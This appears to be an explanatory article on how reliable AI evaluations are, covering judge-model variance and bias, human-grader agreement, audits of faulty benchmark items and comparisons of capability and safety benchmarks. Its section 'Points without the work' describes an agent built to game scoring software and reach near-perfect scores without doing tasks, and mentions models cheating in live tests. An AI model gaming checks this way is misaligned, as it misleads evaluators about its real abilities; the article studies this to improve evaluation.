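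These percentages exaggerate the problem for rankings, because judges differ partly in how strictly they grade overall, which affects all models alike. Even so, three different models came first depending on the judge. Their averages over the five judges were so close (8.75, 8.72 and 8.61) that a small preference was enough to change the order.

Anand separated general severity from the system-grader interaction, which a single judge's score retains however many items the test has. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. One of the nine was deliberately weak and another outdated, so Anand repeated the analysis with the six current ones. The table gives the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items, if each judge marks every answer three times:

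| Benchmark | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 2 | 1 |

Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own, which has a wider scale and supplies reference answers to some questions, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. With the MT-Bench rubric, two judges and 30 items gave the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge and 77 items.

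Published improvements are often smaller than these tests can detect. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 questions, Anand's smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on the five-point scale. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points. The limit is too high because it comes from the generic rubric and the nine-judge panel, but using MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the corresponding figure for 30 items only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56.

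Judges disagree much less when they choose between two answers. In Anand's pairwise experiment, one judge gave a reliability of 0.93 with about 24 items. This figure is high partly because the systems were so unequal, with win rates from 10 to 87 per cent, and small differences were still hard to detect. The smallest detectable difference in win rate was:

| Items | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
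| 30 | 19.1 points | – |
| 500 | 10.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 805 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |

The median published improvement in win rate was 7.0 points. Anand's variance estimate implies that an evaluator using one judge could not detect a difference smaller than 9.2 points, even with unlimited items. This limit is divided by the square root of the number of judges, so an evaluator would need at least four judges to detect a difference of 5 points and at least ten to detect one of 3. These numbers are rough because the estimate is based on 11 systems and four judges.

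### Consistent errors

Rerunning a judge does not reveal a bias that it shows every time. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, the first position should win 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.5 points of it.

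In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. A developer who always puts the new model first would overstate its win rate by about 4.3 points compared with the average of both orders. The advantage varied by system, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Judging each pair in both orders removes the average advantage, but only about 16 per cent of papers in Anand's sample controlled the order.

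Evidence is mixed on whether language models favor longer answers when grading. In pairwise comparisons, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. With rubric scores, Anand found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 on public benchmarks, but the correlation disappeared on questions that specified the length and format of the answer. A correlation does not prove bias, because longer answers may also be better.

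A judge's preference for its own style is harder to isolate. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B rated itself joint first, although it ranked last when all the judges' scores were averaged. This could reflect self-preference, but Qwen may also have been unable to distinguish the five models, since it scored them all between 7.87 and 8.02. Anand found that self-preference explained less than 5 per cent of the system-grader variance.

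Some statistics from psychology cannot detect a judge's errors. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote 210 short science answers and a ten-point checklist for each question, and so knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers, and 180 of the results were readable. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it, treating the answers as the people and the checklist points as the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

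Anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have to give a perfect grader the same poor mark. For K points with an average correlation of r, a standard version of the coefficient is

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With K = 10 and r = 0.098, the formula gives 0.52. It does not isolate the judge's contribution, because one judge with one set of instructions gives no variation between graders to measure. In simulations, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72 per cent.

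Zhu tested two other statistics that people can mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of six points, 90 per cent of the judge's decisions were correct. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark, was 0.52 for the judge and 0.54 for a perfect grader. Livingston-Lewis accuracy, which treats the checklist as a sample from a larger set of possible points, was 0.76 for the judge and 0.75 for a perfect grader. Both statistics are sound, but they describe the answers and the checklist, not the judge's accuracy.

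Comparison with the correct verdicts showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator can see which points to rewrite.

### Comparison with human graders

People also disagree about open-ended answers, so evaluators need to know how well two human graders agree before they can interpret a judge's agreement with one of them. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

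κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed with each other (κ = 0.82) more than the judge model agreed with either of them (κ = 0.69 and 0.64). When the judge erred, it was usually too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers was more often too strict than too lenient. It rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8 per cent of all cases, and accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9 per cent. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction to all judges.

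Percentage agreement can be misleading. Norman and colleagues say that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance. But if win, loss and tie are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85 per cent gives a κ of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the percentage leaves out and κ apparently includes. With those pairs included, a κ of 0.48 would mean about 65 per cent agreement, so the judges seem to be much worse at recognising ties than at picking the better answer.

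Language models can grade more consistently than people. Anand compared graders of article summaries by dividing the system-grader variance by the variance between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for judge models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. But making the judge models' scores more reliable only slightly improved their agreement with the experts. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

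Judge models sometimes agree with each other because they all miss the same legitimate view. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, studied the grading of Thai bar-exam essays. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for groups of graders, was 0.36 for the human panel and 0.77 for three leading judge models. The human graders split over how to mark some cases, and none of 26 judge models reproduced the minority reading. An evaluator who picks the judge model that agrees most with a human panel will tend to pick one that follows the majority.

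A language model that grades human-written answers well may not grade model-written answers well. *BenGER* (2026) tested statistically whether a language model could replace a human grader of German legal work. When its marks were compared with an expert's, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models, which are the kind that AI evaluators need to grade.

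Agreement also varies with the quality being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and judge ratings of single answers correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, reports a κ of 0.40 to 0.80 between two experts, depending on the quality, and of 0.63 to 0.72 between the judges and the experts' average. It cautions against concluding from higher agreement with the average that the judges are better than the experts, because an average contains less noise than one expert's rating.

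The judge's own ability matters more when answers are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct verdict 95.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still spot errors poorly.

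### Using several judges

The simplest way to reduce the influence of any one judge is to rotate among several. Zhu and colleagues propose giving each answer to the next judge in a fixed cycle, which costs no more than using one judge throughout. On MT-Bench, with five judgments per question, a single judge and the full panel ranked different models first in 51 per cent of trials. Rotation reduced this to 20 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for picking a judge at random each time and 27 per cent for having all five judges grade one answer. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, the rate fell from 20 per cent to zero under all three methods. The study compared each method with the panel's average, so these figures don't show that rotation brings scores closer to the truth.

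Averaging scores across several models produces rankings that are more reliable than the scores themselves. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models, each from a different company, score transcripts of earnings calls on 13 measures. Agreed-upon differences between transcripts accounted for only 34 per cent of the variance in scores. When the seven models' scores were averaged, rankings reached a reliability of 0.8 on ten measures, but absolute scores did so on only five. More explicit rules did not improve agreement. The average correlation between models was lowest, at 0.23, on the measure for which the researchers told them exactly which words to count.

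Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, because judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges built from five small open models. Under the same correction used for groups of related test items, the ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges can share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

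Treating several judges' votes on the same pair of answers as independent can make noise look like a finding. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred one side. On one category of prompts, the test gave a significant result in 79 per cent of the draws when it treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52 per cent when it treated each pair as a single observation. On mathematics prompts, the two methods hardly ever disagreed.

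Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every single judge.

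A panel of language-model judges can be unanimous and wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The votes alone cannot distinguish these items from those that all nine judges got right, so finding them requires labels from outside the panel.

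## Reviews and audits of published tests

Finding a wrong answer key usually requires examining the test itself, because rerunning the test or rewording its prompts seldom exposes the error. Reviews examine many benchmarks at once by comparing how their makers describe and justify them. Audits go through the items of a single benchmark and check whether a correct answer would be scored as correct.

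### How researchers build benchmarks

The review of 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these for relevance and left 522, from which 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Some of the results were:

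| What the paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

(A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks.)

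The reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, because the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Only 41 per cent of all benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore have a widely accepted definition. Omitting a definition, as 22 per cent of the papers do, is a clearer problem than using a contested one, which is not necessarily a fault. If experts disagree about what harmlessness is, a benchmark's makers can't settle the matter, but stating their own definition at least tells readers what the score refers to.

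The 53.4 per cent figure is based on a low standard of evidence for validity, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Comparisons with other benchmarks, with people or with a more realistic setting would be stronger evidence, but each appears in only about a third of the papers.

Many benchmark makers also take their items from readily available sources. The review's example is AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's results on AIME problems are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

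The reviewers' judgments also contain errors. Two people independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. If each reviewer is equally likely to err in either direction, each gives the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time, which moves all the reported shares towards one half. A reported 53 per cent would correspond to a true 55 per cent, but a reported 16 per cent would correspond to a true 3 per cent. The error rate is probably much lower for the question behind the 16 per cent figure, because it is easier to see whether a paper contains a statistical test than to judge whether a definition is contested.

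The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review does not show what benchmark makers do now. Miller's recommendations on error bars, for example, appeared in 2024, too late to influence most of these papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

As a demonstration, the reviewers apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people test them before release, and compared models over several runs. They did not analyse the models' errors, and the reviewers would have liked them to keep some items secret. The reviewers judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but are less satisfied with its use as a measure of "logical reasoning", because its makers say that part of the difficulty is reading comprehension.

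*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a broader review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. The researchers found them by starting with well-known critiques of benchmarks and following the references and citations. They sort the criticisms into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to commercial pressure. Because they selected papers that criticise benchmarks, their review can't show how common each problem is, but it is a useful list of things to check.

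Some of the studies they cite give frequencies. In one, Reuel and colleagues examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. At most ten had repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance. Ten of 24 is still a much higher share than 16 per cent, perhaps because prominent benchmarks are better made or because Reuel and colleagues also counted repeated runs.

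Eriksson and colleagues also describe how a benchmark can become a standard without anyone establishing its quality. A team publishes a new model with a new benchmark. When the model becomes popular, other researchers adopt the benchmark to compare their results, so wide use is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

Reviews of papers can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the papers' authors don't know about it. Such faults are hard to remove even when people look for them, as SWE-bench shows.

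Each SWE-bench task comes from a fault that volunteers reported and repaired in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code. After the model changes the code, the harness runs two sets of software tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

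SWE-bench uses software tests to grade repairs, but volunteers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so an equally good one may fail. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers independently judging each one. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks, or 82:

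- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that the task description did not mention. One task required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair failed if the model had given its function any other name.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered extra work. One set of tests came from a repair of three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one of them.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

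All 82 tasks had passed the review by three engineers in 2024. The second audit had more reviewers per task, and it also had a strong model's failed attempts, which can show exactly where a sensible solution and the tests disagree. Finding disagreements this way is much easier than foreseeing every sensible solution.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because it found signs that models had seen the tasks in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. One review of the flagged tasks, in which AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). A separate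 review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

The estimate would be stronger if the engineers had also reviewed a random sample of unflagged tasks, without knowing which tasks had been flagged. That would have shown how many faults the filter missed and how often engineers call a task broken when the filter has not flagged it. The two methods are also not fully independent, because the engineers, after forming their own opinions, could consult the automated analysis before giving a final label.

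Models can apparently pass some tasks classed as broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3 per cent. If 34.1 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 65.9 per cent, so the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 per cent of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient and accept an incomplete repair, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed other broken tasks, by meeting requirements that the description left out or by guessing what an unclear description meant. A model can do this by luck, or because it already knows the original repair, as some models may.

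The faults therefore push scores in both directions, and their net effect is unclear. Tests that are too strict understate models' capabilities, which matters for safety as well as sales. OpenAI says it uses results like these to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Why failed items contain more faults

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them, although people have sometimes quoted it as if it described the whole of SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks are bound to be common among these 138, since a fault is one reason a strong model fails.

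Suppose that 50 of the 500 tasks in a test are faulty and that a model fails all of them, along with 45 of the 450 sound tasks. An audit of its 95 failures would find that 53 per cent of those tasks (50/95) are faulty, although the rate in the whole test is 10 per cent. If a better model failed the same 50 faulty tasks but only 9 of the sound ones, an audit of its 59 failures would find 85 per cent faulty on the same test.

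OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. This is a minimum, because nobody re-examined 362 of the tasks. Some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find because models tend to pass them.

The rate of faulty tasks across the whole test helps in judging how far a score of 40 per cent can be trusted. For the leading models, the rate among failed tasks is more relevant, because further progress on the benchmark has to come from those tasks. If most of them are faulty, a model that gains three points may only have become better at guessing what the tests accept.

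OpenAI also chose which tasks to audit based on where its own model failed. Another company's model may fail on different tasks, and an audit of those might find that a different share are faulty. Because OpenAI competes with other developers on these benchmarks, an audit by an organisation that does not sell models would be welcome.

### Wrong answers in expert-level tests

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, but many contained errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later, after a human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42 per cent of the problems had contained errors.

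Epoch AI found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers (43 per cent), correcting 123 and removing 5. In the fourth and hardest tier, it found faults in 19 of the 50 problems (38 per cent), correcting 12 and removing 7. The hardest problems were therefore no more likely to be faulty, but the faulty ones were harder to repair, with 37 per cent removed compared with 4 per cent in the other tiers.

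The 42 per cent covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, but it includes only the errors that reviewers found. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Humanity's Last Exam is another very hard test, with 2,500 doctorate-level questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected questions from experts around the world and rejected those that leading models could already answer. Reviewers checked the remaining questions in two stages, and the public then had a period to report errors. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, also offered rewards for finding serious mistakes.

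FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

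The exam's makers responded with their own check, added to their paper in 2025, which put the error rate at 18 per cent. The difference between 18 and 30 per cent is large, but neither team was necessarily careless. Published papers can be wrong or apply only under certain conditions, and experts may disagree about whether a contradiction makes an answer wrong or merely debatable. An audit is also a measurement, and its result depends on who judges the answers and how strictly. Neither figure covers the exam's questions in other subjects.

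The makers filtered out questions when a model's answer matched the answer key, which probably raised the error rate. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question seems hard enough to keep. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80 per cent of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. If no model happens to match a wrong key, the filter also keeps all 50 faulty questions. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent (50/240) before any human reviewer sees the questions.

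OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 failed, so the high rate of flawed tasks it found applies to that sample. The same selection does more harm when test makers keep only the questions that models fail, because the high rate of flaws then applies to the test that everyone uses. They can still filter for difficulty, but reviewers then have to check the surviving questions much more thoroughly than a random set.

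The audits used such different methods that their headline rates are not directly comparable:

| Test | What the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks by automated filter, then 286 of them in depth | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 | 42% |
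| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 of 2,500 questions, in two subjects | About 95 | Unknown |

### What wrong answer keys do to scores

If 10 of a test's 100 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, and the missing 10 points look like the model's mistakes. When several good models all score about 90, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate them, even though the models still appear to have room to improve.

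In the simplest case, no model ever gives the wrong answer that the key expects, and the sound items are as hard as the faulty ones. If e is the share of wrong keys, then

expected score = (1 − e) × true share of correct answers

Wrong official answers shrink the gap between any two models by the same factor as their scores, but do not change their expected order. If the errors found in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems all made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent on the old version. Two models that solve 90 and 80 per cent of the problems correctly would have scored about 52 and 46 per cent, and readers would have concluded that the problems were still far too hard for both models.

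Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that after the correction, scores rose for all models and the ranking stayed broadly the same, which seems to fit this pattern. This is a fairly weak source because it is a company's blog post.

Wrong keys can change the order when some models are more likely than others to match them. This can happen easily, because a wrong key often comes from a mistake that a capable person would make, such as forgetting a special case, and a capable model may make the same mistake. Take a test with 90 sound items and 10 wrong keys:

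| | Correct on sound items | Correct on faulty items | Matches the wrong key | Truly correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Model B | 88 | 6 | 4 | 94 | 92 |

The test ranks Model B first with six mistakes and Model A second with none, because four of Model B's mistakes happen to match the test makers' own. Such a reversal is most likely among the best models, because they make few real errors and their scores are close together. A model with a true score of 60 per cent would still score well below both.

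Adding items does not help if the new ones contain errors at the same rate, so a small number of thoroughly checked items can be more useful. An evaluator who cannot check the whole test can start with the items on which the leading models give different answers, since the others do not affect how those models rank.

Readers can also check published scores against a known error rate. If reviewers have found that 10 per cent of a test's answer keys are wrong, and a model scores 96 per cent, it must have matched at least six in ten of those wrong keys. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence on open-ended questions. More likely, the model learned the official answers or the reviewers were mistaken about the errors.

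### Points without the work

The audits above mostly found tests that failed to give credit for good work. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, checked eight influential benchmarks for AI agents for the opposite fault, giving credit for work that was not done. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that the team built solely to satisfy the scoring software. Without solving any of the tasks, the agent scored 100 per cent, or close to it, on six of the benchmarks. It scored about 98 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer.

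The team attributes the problem mainly to poor isolation. An agent needs broad access to a computer to do its work, and in these benchmarks it could also access things the scoring depended on. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, said that makers of agent benchmarks often skip the design stages in which software developers traditionally dealt with such problems.

The result shows that a score could come about in this way, but not that any published score did, since most agents try to do the task they are given. But some models have cheated in live tests, so it is unsafe to assume that no agent will find the same weaknesses. A score on a benchmark with these weaknesses needs additional evidence, such as a record of what the agent did.

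The Berkeley method's results are unusually easy to interpret. Auditing answer keys requires experts who know the right answers, and they may disagree, but anyone can see that an agent that does none of the tasks should score zero, not 100 per cent. Benchmark makers could run the same kind of check before release, and Wang's group has developed a tool that automatically searches benchmarks for such weaknesses.

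### What an error-free test can still miss

Auditors find only the kinds of fault they look for. They increasingly use AI, which lets them check thousands of items, and OpenAI says that faults are easier to find now than even a short time ago. But a model that reviews a question may make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the review won't reveal the error. The same problem arises when all the models on a judging panel agree on a wrong answer.

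Correcting every faulty item would still not establish what a test measures. A bar exam may have a perfect answer key, clear questions and secure scoring software. But Eriksson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". Answering that objection requires comparing exam results with performance in legal work.

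Auditors who check only existing items will also miss what the tests leave out. In another study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, Blagec and colleagues compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks did not match the clinicians' needs, and there were none for the tasks they wanted help with most urgently.

Sometimes a model gets correctly labelled items right for a reason unrelated to the construct. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the chest. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in the dataset had been taken after the tube was in place, and the model had learned to recognise the tube. An auditor who compared each label with its image would have found nothing wrong, because the patients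 did have collapsed lungs. The researchers discovered the problem when they removed the images showing a tube and the model's performance fell by more than 20 per cent.

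## Whether tests of the same ability agree

Comparing a test with other tests can sometimes expose errors that an audit of its items misses. The comparison provides convergent evidence if the test agrees with others of the same construct, and discriminant evidence if it agrees less with tests of a different construct.

### Campbell and Fiske's comparison

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations between all the results. Suppose they measure reasoning and knowledge, each with multiple-choice questions and with essays. The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes:

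| Pair of tests | In common | If traits matter most | If methods matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning by essay | Trait | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by multiple choice | Method | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by essay | Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If methods matter most, a high score on the multiple-choice reasoning test may mainly show that a model is good at multiple choice.

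If all three correlations were 0.7, the tests would agree well but would give no evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Kearns makes this point about mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Models that do well on the MATH benchmark should also do well on FrontierMath. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, the benchmarks may measure only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

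Researchers often use rank correlations for such comparisons, because these depend only on the order of the models. Spearman's rank correlation for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another. Four of them differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order on both tests and two are not, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two measures use different scales, and here 0.8 and 0.6 describe the same agreement.

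### One ability or two

Item response theory makes it possible to compare tests item by item. Its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, contains only a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, 50 per cent at difficulty 1 and 27 per cent at difficulty 2.

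To see whether two benchmarks measure the same ability, researchers can fit this formula once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hold back some of the results from the fitting and check which version predicts them better.

Suppose that all items have difficulty 0, that model A solves 73 per cent of benchmark X and 27 per cent of benchmark Y, and that model B does the reverse. If each model has a single ability, the estimate for both is 0, and the formula predicts a 50 per cent chance of success on every item. If each model has a separate ability for each benchmark, 1 on the one it did better on and −1 on the other, the predictions match the results. The AUC, a common measure of such predictions, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen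 wrong one, counting ties as half. In this example, the AUC is 0.50 with one ability per model and 0.73 with two, a gain of 0.23. If A solved 73 per cent of both benchmarks and B solved 27 per cent of both, separate abilities would bring no gain.

This method needs results for every item, which developers often don't publish. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that developers should publish them, because total scores cannot show whether a benchmark's items measure one thing. For example, an item that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key.

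The method also assumes that one ability is enough to describe a model's results on a benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted statistical models of this general kind to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. For tracking language models during training, a separate ability for each benchmark worked better than a single ability for all six or versions with several abilities at once.

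### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues use both rank correlations and item response theory in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. Campbell and Fiske's design requires every trait to be measured by every method. Existing benchmarks do not meet this requirement, so the team gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label and compared the groups. For example, they applied the label "safety detection" both to a benchmark whose makers wanted to test "safety discrimination capabilities" and to one whose makers called it a "content safety dataset".

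The capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety labels are refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks. The team dropped four because they were saturated, with the best model barely ahead of the median, and four because scores depended on whether a model answered in the expected format. On one of these, bAbI, the prompt required a one-word reply, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a route such as "west north", so 47 models scored zero on all 52.

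Benchmarks with the same label agreed much better when they tested capabilities than when they tested safety, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model's rank on one bias benchmark may be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

The item-by-item analysis covers 37 benchmarks. Its results are averages over pairs of benchmarks:

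| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

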